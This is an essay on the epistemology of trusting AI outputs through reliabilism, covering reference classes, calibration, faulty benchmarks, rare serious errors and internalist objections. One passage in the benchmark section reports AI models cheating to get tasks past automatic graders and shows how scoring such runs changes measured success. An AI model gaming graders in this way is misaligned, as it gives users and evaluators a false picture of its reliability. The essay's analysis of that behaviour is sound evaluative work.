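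Image classifiers show why a local measure of reliability is attractive. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) tested one that recognised vehicles perfectly in their typical positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it got 97% of the possible poses wrong and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Hardly anyone would conclude that its answer for an upright bus is worthless. On Buijsman's view, reliability should be measured over cases with similar inputs and similar answers, which makes the classifier reliable for the upright bus but not for the overturned one. For the patient with the rare mole, the measure would be something like the 68% figure.

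The weak point is the size of the range. Someone who multiplies by adding gets two times two right, so the method would look perfect if the range contained only that problem. Buijsman accepts that the range must be neither too small nor too large, but he has no formula for its size. Similarity is also hard to define. Two photographs can match almost pixel for pixel when one shows a harmless mole and the other an early melanoma, while photographs of the same mole under two lamps can have very different pixels. For the doctor, the useful measure of similarity is a dermatologist's sense of which moles are alike, and developers who want to use it have to build it into the test from the start.

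Some answers may not fit any useful class. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagines a historian who concludes that a king freed an enslaved people. His evidence is a later chronicle, coins and pottery bearing thanks to the king, a complaint that the king gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities, and a pamphlet that calls the slaves commodities. The type "inferring from evidence" is too broad because it includes many bad arguments, while "inferring from these four finds" is too narrow because it has happened only once. Baker-Hytch argues that no type gives the right verdict in cases like this. BenevolentAI's suggestion of baricitinib for COVID-19 looks similar because the system combined many separate findings about one drug and one new disease.

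Any class also needs a time period, and Frise treats choosing one as a separate problem. Forecasters predict storms better than they did before modern instruments, and a more erratic climate could make them worse again. If a process's reliability today depends on its whole record so far, a skin model with five good years behind it would still count as reliable for some time after a faulty software update. If reliability depends only on answers given around the same time, the model would stop counting as reliable almost at once, but there would be very few answers to judge it by.

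Reliabilists may not be the only people with this problem. Bishop argues that some version of it affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who relies on a source after reflecting on its record has to choose which record to look at. An internalist's doctor who cites the 950 correct answers still has to explain why she cites that figure and not the 68. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, rejects Bishop's conclusion. Even if Bishop is right, the reliabilist's version seems harder, because it requires a correct class to exist even when nobody knows what it is, while the internalist can tell the doctor to use the best figure she has for moles she knows to be like this one.

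### The inspector who never looks

Suppose everyone agrees on the class. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, doubts that a high success rate within it is enough. In his example, a factory knows that exactly one in every thousand of its widgets is defective and gives two inspectors a device for finding the bad ones. Jones uses the device carefully on each widget, but it is difficult to operate and she makes a mistake 0.3% of the time. Smith plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without looking. Smith is right 999 times in 1,000, which is more often than Jones, who is right about 997 times.

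When his manager complains, Smith offers to bet, at even odds, on any widget where he and Jones disagree. In a batch of 1,000, Jones rejects about four widgets, the one defective widget and three good ones, so Smith would win about three bets in four.

Adler thinks Jones can still know that a widget is OK, but Smith can't. If the widget were defective, Smith would have stamped it "OK" anyway, whereas Jones would normally have caught it. Smith is entitled to be 99.9% confident and no more, while Jones can simply accept that the widget is fine. Adler adds that Smith's method already meets the statistical standard for a good reference class, since the widgets have no relevant feature by which to divide it. So better rules for choosing classes wouldn't solve the problem.

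A reliabilist has a partial answer, which is to count the two kinds of verdict separately. Jones's overall rate is lower than Smith's because most of her few rejections are mistakes. When she stamps a widget "OK", she is almost never wrong. Adler calculates the relevant figure for a third inspector, Brown, who uses the device and also takes into account that only one widget in a thousand is bad. The chance that a widget is fine, given an "OK" reading, is

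(0.997 × 0.999) / (0.997 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999997.

That is comfortably higher than Smith's 0.999. Adler isn't satisfied, partly because he doubts that Jones's error rate should enter into her individual judgements. He also asks whether Brown, on finding a widget defective, may accept this outright or should keep some doubt. On the factory's figures Brown should keep a lot of doubt, since about three in four rejections are mistakes, and this seems to favour the reliabilist. Part of the objection survives, though, because Smith's own rate is still 99.9%, and a theory that requires only a high rate has to call his beliefs justified, however much better Jones's are.

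Suppose that 1% of the moles seen in a clinic are malignant. A program that always prints "benign" is right 99% of the time, while the skin model is right 95% of the time. If accuracy were the only criterion, the doctor should switch to the program, even though it never examines the photograph.

Counting the verdicts separately helps here too. Suppose the skin model catches 90% of malignant moles and clears 95% of benign ones. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have a malignant mole and 9,900 don't:

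| | Malignant moles (100) | Benign moles (9,900) | Right overall | Wrong when the answer is "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin model | 90 caught, 10 missed | 9,405 cleared, 495 false alarms | about 95% | 10 of 9,415, or about 1 in 940 |
| Program that always prints "benign" | 0 caught, 100 missed | 9,900 cleared | 99% | 100 of 10,000, or 1 in 100 |

The program's answer doesn't change the doctor's estimate that the mole has a 1 in 100 chance of being malignant. The skin model's answer of "benign" lowers that estimate to about 1 in 940, even though the model has a lower overall score than the program. Accuracy measures how often a source is right, which is separate from how much its answer should change someone's mind.

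Palermos (2023) argues that reliabilists have entirely neglected two measures that separate such cases. Recall is the share of malignant moles that a system catches, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it clears. The program has perfect specificity and a recall of zero. Palermos connects these measures with the aim of knowing most or all cases of some kind, such as everyone who has caught a virus, rather than getting a single belief right. A clinic that screens for melanoma aims to find most or all cases, so recall should matter to it even if each "benign" result is very likely to be true.

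### How much a sample can establish

Common advice is to use the narrowest class for which good figures exist, but narrow classes contain few cases. With 882 right out of 900, the model's true rate on common moles is probably within about a point of 98%. With 68 right out of 100, its true rate on rare moles could plausibly be from about 58% to 77%. For a type with a dozen photographs, we can learn very little from the test.

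These ranges assume that the developers ran the test properly. Grote and colleagues explain that if the test cases are a random sample from the same population as future cases, the success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy, and a large gap between the two becomes less likely as the sample grows. This guarantee is about the sampling procedure, so a particular sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. The guarantee fails if the developers used the same cases to choose the model. If they tried twenty versions on the 1,000 photographs and kept the best, part of its score would be luck. Developers therefore set the test cases aside during training and, strictly speaking, can use them only once.

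A system with a perfect score may still make errors. If its true error rate is *p*, its chance of making no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after a perfect score one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. The 95% means that a system with an error rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The probability that this particular system's rate is below the limit may not be 95%, since it also depends on how good such systems usually are.

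The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred photographs of the same thirty moles are closer to thirty tests than to three hundred. Even a large, clean test may not reflect how the system behaves in use, because the cases, the surroundings and the way people treat it can all change.

### When stated confidence helps

Many systems attach a number to each answer, such as "benign, 98%". The doctor wants a success rate for her own case, and this number is one only if the system is calibrated. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at every level of confidence. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are true.

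Calibrated confidence scores can still be unhelpful for judging a single answer. If the skin model attached "95%" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 test photographs, but the doctor would learn nothing beyond the overall score. If it attached "98%" to common moles and "68%" to rare ones, it would also be calibrated, and much more useful, because the doctor could tell the safer answers from the riskier ones. She could then accept the 98% verdicts and send the others to a dermatologist.

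Calibration also depends on the reference class. The version that always gives 95% is calibrated over the whole test but overconfident by 27 points on rare moles. Calibration on one set of cases may not carry over to another. The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested was highly confident when it mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. So the doctor can treat "98%" as the rate of correct answers on cases like hers only if someone has compared such numbers with the truth on those cases.

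### When the test itself is faulty

So far we have assumed that the test scores answers correctly. Tests of AI systems on harder tasks often rely on answer keys or automatic graders that can be wrong, and their errors make the measured success rate wrong too.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model has to fix a fault in existing software and automatic tests judge the result. *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers an audit of the tasks that OpenAI published in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or roughly one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% can't be assumed to apply to the other tasks, because the auditors picked the ones where faults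 were most likely.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. This inflates scores, while faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

Epoch had to correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore success rates on different sets of problems, checked against different answer keys, so a higher score on the new version need not mean that any model improved.

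Sometimes the answer key is correct but people disagree about what counts as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR got three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

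A model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 honestly, gets 20 past the grader by cheating and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% (60 out of 80) if the evaluators drop those runs. Someone deciding whether to believe the model's next answer probably needs the 60%, because a run that fools the grader hasn't produced a correct answer. None of the three figures measures what the model could do if it stopped cheating, since nobody knows how many of those 20 tasks it would have solved honestly.

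## Rare serious errors and how reliable is reliable enough

A success rate counts every error the same. The skin model would score 95% whether its fifty mistakes led to needless biopsies or untreated melanomas. Humphreys thought this made reliabilism the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk that Durán quotes, he argued that a source's success "needs to be balanced with the severity of the errors" it makes. He worried about what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors, which are too rare to change the success rate much but so bad that a single one should make people stop calling the system reliable.

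Durán gives the example of a program that identifies crime suspects from images of their faces. After naming the right person every time, it names an innocent one. Experts who judge the program by its record could keep using it, since one mistake hardly changes its success rate and DNA evidence may catch the error. But where there is no DNA evidence, the program's answer may be most of the case against someone.

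Humphreys gave no rule for telling serious errors from ordinary ones. Durán assumes that the relevant community will recognise them, and adds that they need not have a moral or political character. An error could therefore count as serious because of the harm it does or because it shows that something is badly wrong with the system. If the skin model classified a photograph of a tennis ball as a benign mole, nobody would be harmed, but the doctor would have a new reason to doubt the model. If it missed a melanoma that three dermatologists had also missed, the harm could be terrible, but she would learn little about the model beyond what she already knew from its error rate.

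### A rocket and a patient

Durán's main example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, which ended in an explosion about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function, useful only before lift-off, kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. It produced a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed that was too large for its storage format. This error shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that had not happened.

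Durán describes the software as statistically reliable up to that point, since it had worked on Ariane 4 and in all testing on Ariane 5. The Board's findings don't support the claim about testing, because nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, on which horizontal speed builds up five times as fast as on Ariane 4. The software would presumably have failed on every such flight. Its good record belonged to a different reference class, and the explosion was evidence that its success rate on Ariane 5 flights was close to zero. A reliabilist can therefore agree with Humphreys that one failure was enough to end trust in it.

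The other example is NarxCare, a commercial system in the United States that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids or overdosing. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, retells the story of Kathryn, who has endometriosis and controlled most of her pain with opioids. A hospital sent her home without explanation while she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist stopped treating her. She eventually worked out that her score was very high because strong medicines for her sick pets had been prescribed in her name, but she couldn't find a way to clear her record.

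Durán writes that NarxCare was surely reliable for all the other cases, which would make Kathryn's a rare error in a good system, but this is doubtful. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model from documentation the company had released, using Californian prescription records and a national database of insurance claims. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome the model is meant to predict. The company reported 0.75, but the rebuilt models' precision was only 0.01 to 0.32.

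The comparison is rough because the company trained its model on overdose deaths, while the Californian records only showed who had received treatment for addiction. The real system may also include steps that the company hasn't disclosed. Wang and colleagues do not claim that NarxCare's outputs are wrong, and KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* mentions a peer-reviewed study that found the scores potentially useful for initial screening. Even so, a precision of 0.75 means that one flag in four is a mistake. Kathryn's case was serious, but wrongly flagged patients may be fairly common.

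High success rates can hide errors like these. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that an opioid risk score from Epic, a medical records software company, had a 99.7% success rate in identifying low-risk patients. But the score flagged only 185, or about 8%, of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Both figures can be true because most patients have neither.

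### Durán's defence

Durán accepts that serious errors are a problem for reliabilism, but thinks they are a problem for every other theory too. Durán takes three kinds of error from the computer scientist Judea Pearl (faults in the program, flaws in the method, and changes in the environment) and connects them to his own reliability indicators. He argues that a serious error happens when an indicator is inadequate (it holds only in some conditions), incorrect or missing. He then proposes a condition for each case, plus one for errors that are pure accidents.

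This is a good way to investigate a failure, but it doesn't distinguish serious errors from ordinary ones. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that ordinary errors also come from inadequate, incorrect or missing indicators, and Durán agreed in principle. Missing indicators are also easy to name afterwards. Once people know about Kathryn's pets, they can say that the assessment of NarxCare lacked a check on whose medicines were in the records, but nobody had listed that check beforehand.

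Some errors are accidents of a single run, as when electrical interference flips a bit in memory. Durán calls these epistemic bad luck and thinks they shouldn't count against the system. To identify them, he suggests running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

Rerunning a model can separate random errors from systematic ones when the fault is in the hardware, but it works less well for errors of classification. The skin model does the same arithmetic every time, so if it calls a melanoma benign today, it will do so again tomorrow. All fifty of its errors would count as systematic, including those that everyone had accepted as part of a 5% error rate. A language model that picks its words partly at random has the opposite problem. Suppose it recommends a dangerous dose one time in twenty in response to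 a certain question. After one dangerous answer, a single rerun will give a safe one 19 times out of 20, and the user may put the first answer down to bad luck although the error rate is still 5%. She would also have no reason to rerun the model unless she already knew the answer was wrong.

The reviewer objected that people can't always rerun a system, citing Ariane 5. Durán replied that Ariane 5 is better understood as a case of an incorrect indicator. He could have added that the software could still be rerun after the rocket was lost. Investigators ran it on a computer with the trajectory from the flight, and it failed in the same way. The flight itself had included a rerun of sorts, since the main and backup units ran identical software. Engineers had added the backup to cope with random hardware faults, but it did not protect against a design mistake.

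The rerun came too late, since according to the Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault before launch. The reviewer also said that it would be wrong to dismiss a disaster just because its cause was random, and Durán doesn't really answer this objection. If a random fault destroyed one rocket in fifty, the next flight would still be just as dangerous, even if each loss were put down to bad luck.

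Face-recognition software may work well until a pandemic puts people in surgical masks. In such cases Durán asks for conditional reliability, meaning that an indicator supports a system in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. Until someone shows this, people should suspend their trust without discarding the system, just as they would stop trusting their eyesight in fog until the fog lifts.

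That is sensible, and it would have saved Ariane 5 if the engineers had applied it. But they already knew about the new trajectory, and the project partners agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. Someone also has to see that a change in conditions matters, which is harder with a trained model because nobody can explain its errors.

When an indicator was wrong from the start, Durán applies an anti-defeat clause. A person may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would stop her believing the output, in which case she must revise her view. In his example, someone trusts Wu and Zhang's face classifier because it measures facial features such as the distance between the eyes, but it wrongly labels the fifth photograph "criminal". Theories of crime give her a better indicator that excludes facial traits, so she can no longer rely on the old one.

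The clause depends heavily on what "available" means. The Ariane 5 engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of failure and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The trajectory data could have shown that this was wrong for one variable, but there is no evidence that anyone used the data to check. The engineers were justified until the rocket exploded if a defeater is available only when someone has it in mind, but not if it is enough that they could have found it. Durán doesn't choose between these two meanings.

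He also says that the clause doesn't require people to revise past beliefs they justified with the old indicator. That can't be right for the face classifier. If the way it sorts faces has nothing to do with crime, the user has no better reason to believe its verdicts on the first four photographs than its verdict on the fifth.

Technical checks may have nothing to find when an indicator is missing. Durán therefore gives extra weight to debate, testing and other scrutiny by the relevant community, which can take precedence over the other indicators. He says the error in Kathryn's case also came from doctors who didn't check her medical history. If they had checked it, and the community had confirmed that the system was otherwise reliable, people could have kept relying on NarxCare.

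Bamboo Health, which makes NarxCare, gives similar advice, describing its overdose score as a prompt to look further into a patient's dispensing history. Pozzi explains that this may not happen in practice because doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk a reputation for overprescribing, which could cost them their licence. They also have no way to send a correction back into the system. Kathryn had already looked into her score herself, and it made no difference to the score.

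### Does scrutiny require understanding?

Durán describes this last step as a partial return to a human-centred epistemology. That could look like a retreat, because computational reliabilism was supposed to justify beliefs without anyone having to understand the system.

The retreat is only partial, because nobody has to follow the computation to find an error like Kathryn's. A doctor would need to know that a pet's prescriptions can appear under the owner's name and that the score counts those records. The second fact concerns the system's inputs, not how it combines them. The defence therefore still doesn't require the kind of understanding that advocates of transparency want, but it does rely on people who understand the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer.

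Checking an answer also changes what justifies believing it. After a doctor has gone through Kathryn's history, her belief that Kathryn isn't misusing drugs rests on that history, not on NarxCare's reliability. This helps only with the answers people check, and they use such systems to avoid checking most of them. Durán agrees that checking everything would defeat the purpose and wants scrutiny only for critical outputs, such as a flag for drug misuse. A flag is easy to notice, but when the skin model calls a melanoma benign, the screen shows the same word as for a harmless mole. For answers like that, the doctor has only an error rate to go on and has to decide whether it is low enough.

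### How stakes set the threshold

Suppose the model says "benign". The doctor can accept this and send the patient home, or she can order a biopsy, which we'll assume always gives the right result. There are two mistakes she could make:

| | Mole is malignant | Mole is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Send the patient home | cost of a missed cancer, *M* | no cost |
| Order a biopsy | no cost | cost of a needless biopsy, *B* |

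The costs include everything that matters to the patient, such as pain, scarring and loss of life, and not only money. Let *p* be the chance that the mole is malignant given that the model has said "benign". If she sends many such patients home, the average cost per patient is *p* × *M*. If she orders a biopsy for all of them, it is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Sending them home is better when

*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

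which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the limit on the chance of error is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, so the doctor should act on "benign" only if she can be more than 99% confident in it. Suppose the answer has a 98% chance of being right. If a needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm, sending the patient home does 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 units of harm on average, while a biopsy does 0.98. She should order the biopsy, even though the mole is very probably harmless.

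The 98% has to be the chance that this particular answer is right, which can differ a lot from the model's overall accuracy. In the clinic where 1% of moles are malignant, the skin model's "benign" answers were wrong only about once in 940, well under the limit. The program that always prints "benign" has an error rate exactly at the limit, so a doctor who had only that program would have no reason to prefer either option.

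The limit also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a dermatologist could examine the mole at a tenth of the cost of a biopsy and would never miss a cancer. The limit then falls to about 1 in 990, so an error rate of 1 in 940 is slightly too high. The same answer from the same model is therefore good enough for a clinic without a dermatologist, but not for a clinic with one on site.

This calculation supports part of Humphreys's objection. Suppose the consequences of errors set the limit at 4 missed cancers per 10,000 "benign" answers. If developers check 10,000 independent answers and find no missed cancer, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is within the limit. If they find just one, that upper bound rises to about 4.7 in 10,000, which is above the limit. The observed success rate has dropped by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but the doctor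 no longer has enough evidence to act on the model's answers. A reliabilist can accept this, because the one error matters as evidence about the rate. Humphreys made the stronger claim that a serious error could undermine trust even if the rate stayed acceptable.

### Do stakes change what is justified?

That stronger claim is easier to defend if one accepts pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified. Suppose a medical student sees the patient's photograph in an online quiz. She uses the same model, gets the same answer and knows that it has a 98% chance of being right, but she loses only a point if it is wrong. On this view, the student may be justified in believing that the mole is benign while the doctor is not, although they have the same evidence. Philosophers who reject this view, often called purists, hold that both are justified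 to the same degree and that stakes affect only what it is sensible to do.

The main argument for encroachment links belief to action. If the doctor is justified in believing that the mole is benign, it seems she should be able to treat it as benign. At 98% she shouldn't, so she isn't justified in believing it. Purists deny the link because someone can be justified in believing that her house won't burn down this year and still be sensible to insure it. Defenders of encroachment can reply that she is only justified in believing that it *probably* won't burn down, and that the doctor should likewise believe only that the mole is probably benign. Part of the dispute is whether a justified belief settles a question or only makes one answer highly probable.

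Under encroachment, the cost of a biopsy can affect whether the doctor's belief is justified. If biopsies became three times as costly, her limit would rise from 1% to about 2.9%, and the 98% answer would be good enough to act on. Her belief that the mole is benign would then become justified, though nothing about the mole or the model had changed. That seems wrong if justification is about truth.

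But purists have a problem too. Durán's theory requires a system's outputs to be true "most of the time", and a model that is right 51% of the time would meet that requirement. Few people would say that such a model justifies a doctor in believing that a mole is benign. Purists therefore need a higher threshold, but it is hard to see why 95% would be a better choice than 90% or 99%. They could avoid a threshold by talking only about degrees of justification, but then Durán's definition would need rewriting, because it treats justification as something a belief either has or lacks.

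Some writers place the problem outside the theory of knowledge. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) suggest that reliabilism fails to provide the moral justification that people also need in certain high-stakes domains. This fits the purist view, and so does having developers report how often each kind of answer is wrong while each clinic works out its own limit. Schmidt and Blatt also appeal to moral and legal consequences, but to argue that users must assess a system before relying on it.

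Kathryn's case suggests another reason to keep the two apart. Suppose a doctor who sees her score must decide whether to believe that she is misusing opioids. If he wrongly trusts her, he could lose his licence. If he wrongly refuses her, she is left in pain. A fairly small chance of misuse is enough to refuse the prescription if only the risk to him counts, but the chance would have to be much larger if only her pain counts. If stakes affect justification, we have to decide whose stakes matter. If the doctor's do, he could be justified in believing that she misuses drugs on quite thin evidence. A purist can say that the evidence is equally thin whatever he stands to lose, and can blame him separately for ignoring her pain.

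## Whether the user needs reasons to think the system reliable

The doctor can compare an error rate of 1 in 940 with a limit of 1 in 100 only if she knows the error rate. Process reliabilism doesn't require her to know it. If the skin model is right often enough, her belief is justified even if she has never heard of any test of the model and couldn't say why she trusts it. Internalists think this is a mistake, and their best-known arguments are stories about people who get true beliefs from a highly reliable source that they have no reason to trust.

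### Norman, Truetemp and the unexplained program

In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) retells a story that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman is clairvoyant, and his compelling hunches are always correct, but he has never checked his record and has no evidence for or against having such a power. He gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. A reliable process produced the belief, so the simple version of process reliabilism implies that it is justified.

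BonJour argued that Norman's belief about the president isn't justified. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it, so it can't support his belief about the president. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to drop the idea as an unfounded hunch. Either way, BonJour concluded, Norman is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" in holding the belief about the president.

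In Keith Lehrer's story, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the brain of a man called Truetemp. It measures the temperature very accurately and gives him thoughts about it. He suddenly thinks that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking. Beddor points out that the precision makes the story more forceful, because ordinary people can't tell the temperature that exactly and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different from them.

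Suppose the doctor finds a program on her computer that nobody has mentioned to her. She gives it the photograph of the mole and it prints "benign". The program is right 99% of the time, but she doesn't know that, or who made it, or whether anyone has tested it. She is in the same position as Norman. She has no basis for assuming that the program is good, and without that assumption she has no basis for believing what it prints. If it printed "melanoma, 0.83 mm deep", a measurement that normally takes a biopsy, she would be in Truetemp's position.

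The internalist can strengthen the objection by adding a second program that answers at random. The doctor knows equally little about both and believes whichever she happens to open. A simple reliabilist has to say that her belief is justified if she opened the reliable one, even though she would have believed the other just as readily.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence that he isn't clairvoyant. If he were, he would surely have noticed by now that he kept forming beliefs he couldn't explain and that they kept turning out to be true, but he hasn't. Goldman's theory already covered such cases, since it counts a belief as justified only if a reliable process produced it and no defeater undermines it. The doctor also has a defeater. She knows that developers of good diagnostic software usually publish their tests, so a program with no named maker and no documents is probably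 not a good one.

Beddor tests this reply with the case of a baby who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby hasn't lived long enough for a lack of evidence to count against his belief. Beddor is inclined to think the belief is justified, though he grants that others may find it less justified than the baby's beliefs from sight and hearing. If Beddor is right, Norman's belief is unjustified because of what he knows about the world as an adult, and a lack of reasons to trust his hunches would not have been enough to make it so.

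This seems to be the reliabilist's best reply, but reliabilism with a defeater clause requires nearly the same of most AI users as internalism does. Any adult who has heard that AI systems make confident mistakes is in a position like adult Norman's. She needs something to offset that knowledge, such as a test result or experience of the system on questions she could check. The clearest exception would be a child who grew up asking a reliable assistant about everything and had not yet learned that such assistants can be wrong.

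The clause also needs an account of defeaters. In 1979 Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her not to hold it. He meant processes such as recalling evidence she already has and working out what it implies, not gathering new evidence.

One of Beddor's counterexamples also applies in the clinic. Suppose a nurse who is usually right tells the doctor that the skin model fails with the hospital's new cameras. An engineer then explains that the nurse was thinking of a different model, so the doctor can trust the skin model again. But believing the nurse is still a reliable process she could use, and using it would lead her to give up her belief. Goldman's account therefore wrongly implies that the belief remains defeated.

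Reliabilists could limit the account to processes that she could and *should* have used. But "should" here means what she ought to do to be justified, so the theory would no longer explain justification by success rates alone. That would be a serious loss for Goldman, who wanted such an explanation. The loss is probably acceptable for computational reliabilism, whose main purpose is to establish when people may believe a computer.

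Another reply is that these powers have the wrong kind of origin. Jack Lyons holds that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that is partly innate and partly learned, which rules out Truetemp's implant. This reply is hard to use in defence of trusting machines, since the doctor neither inherited nor learned the skin model. She could say that she infers her belief from the word on the screen, but the inference needs a premise linking the word to the mole, and Norman's problem is that he has no reason to accept such a premise.

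### The careful user of a rigged system

Internalists also argue that a belief can be justified even when the process behind it is unreliable. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, credits the argument to Stewart Cohen, who first published it with Lehrer in 1983. In Graham's version, Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her psychological duplicate, but she floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. Nearly everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way of finding out. Internalists say that her beliefs are as justified as Norma's, because she responds to her experience exactly as she ought.

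A rigged medical system could put a doctor in much the same position. Suppose she studies a detailed test report, confirms that the test photographs resemble hers, and tries the system on fifty of her own old cases, all of which it gets right. But a fraudster has forged the report and stored the answers to the hospital's old cases in the system, which answers new ones at random. Her beliefs about new patients come from an unreliable process, yet it is hard to say what she did wrong.

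Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, reply that such a believer is blameless but not justified. Beddor illustrates this with a driver who doesn't know that his speedometer has just broken. It shows 59 miles an hour when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone, so he is speeding but has a good excuse. On this view, the deceived doctor has an excuse too.

Beddor doubts that this reply is enough. Vicki seems to believe as she should, since denying that there is a tree in front of her, or suspending judgement, would be no better. The reply also depends on the claim that people who call her justified are confusing justification with blamelessness, and there is little independent evidence for that.

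The medical case raises a further difficulty. Suppose a trainee at the end of a double shift accepts the model's answers because she is too exhausted to wonder whether anyone has tested it. She may be blameless too, but the careful doctor's belief is clearly better held than hers, so blamelessness doesn't explain the difference. According to Graham, reliabilists who deny that Vicki is justified usually grant that she is rational, and "rational" describes the careful doctor better than "blameless" does. But reliabilists who grant this have accepted, under a different name, most of what internalists were defending.

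Other reliabilists assess a process by its reliability in worlds other than the victim's. In 1986 Goldman proposed that a process justifies beliefs if it is reliable in normal worlds, meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He abandoned this two years later, partly because of a case he credited to Cohen. In it, aliens detect distant events by clairvoyance waves much as people see by light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance doesn't work in normal worlds.

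For the doctor, the idea still has some appeal, because trusting a device after studying a careful test report usually works. But this depends on describing her process as "trusting a well-documented device". If the process is "trusting this model", it is as unreliable in ordinary conditions as it was in the clinic, so the generality problem returns.

None of these replies fully removes the impression that the careful doctor did something right that the reliability of her process doesn't measure. A patient with an undetected melanoma has good reason to care whether the model was reliable, but the doctor deciding whether to trust it can only go by the reasons she has.

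### What computational reliabilism already requires

Durán and Formanek's original account has two steps. The first goes from a reliable simulation to a justified belief in its result. In the second, a researcher has to give reasons for thinking a checking procedure reliable. The second step brings back the JJ ("justified justification") principle, which Goldman rejected. According to this principle, a method can give someone a justified belief only if the method is itself justified. The first step doesn't depend on the principle.

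This concession meets only part of the internalist's demand, because it applies to people who vouch for a system's reliability and not to users who simply believe its output. A doctor who knows nothing about her excellent program still passes the first of their two steps.

Schmidt and Blatt want to extend the requirement, arguing that asking for reasons makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide people's actions, and that anyone it guides needs reasons. Someone deciding whether to use a system can judge its reliability only from the evidence she has, so "Trust it if it is reliable" doesn't help her if she has no evidence either way.

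That argument shows that people need reasons in order to choose systems responsibly. It doesn't show that a belief is unjustified when its holder never chose the system, and Schmidt and Blatt don't deny that reliability can justify such a belief even if the holder has no reason to think the system reliable.

Their main example is KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software. A police officer might send the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory and rely on the radiation map it draws. The map is currently designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but radiation can also come from things that aren't solid, and gamma rays can overlay alpha or beta radiation without the map showing it. An untrained officer may believe an area is safe because it looks clear on the map, while an officer who knows these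 limits will not.

Schmidt and Blatt therefore distinguish "computer reliability", how often a system's results match the facts, from "human-computer reliability", how often the people using it end up with true beliefs. The skin model's score of 950 out of 1,000 measures only computer reliability. Doctors might do better than the model if they ignore its answers to blurred photographs, or worse if they take "benign" to mean that the patient never needs another check. To know how far its doctors' beliefs are justified, a hospital has to test the doctors while they use the model.

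Schmidt and Blatt think that, if pragmatic encroachment is correct, higher moral stakes raise the success rate a process needs to count as reliable and also require the person to have more thorough reasons. An officer in a real bomb laboratory would need a better case for trusting the map than one in a training hall. They add that an overall success rate may not be enough where the robot detects people, since errors could fall mostly on particular social groups.

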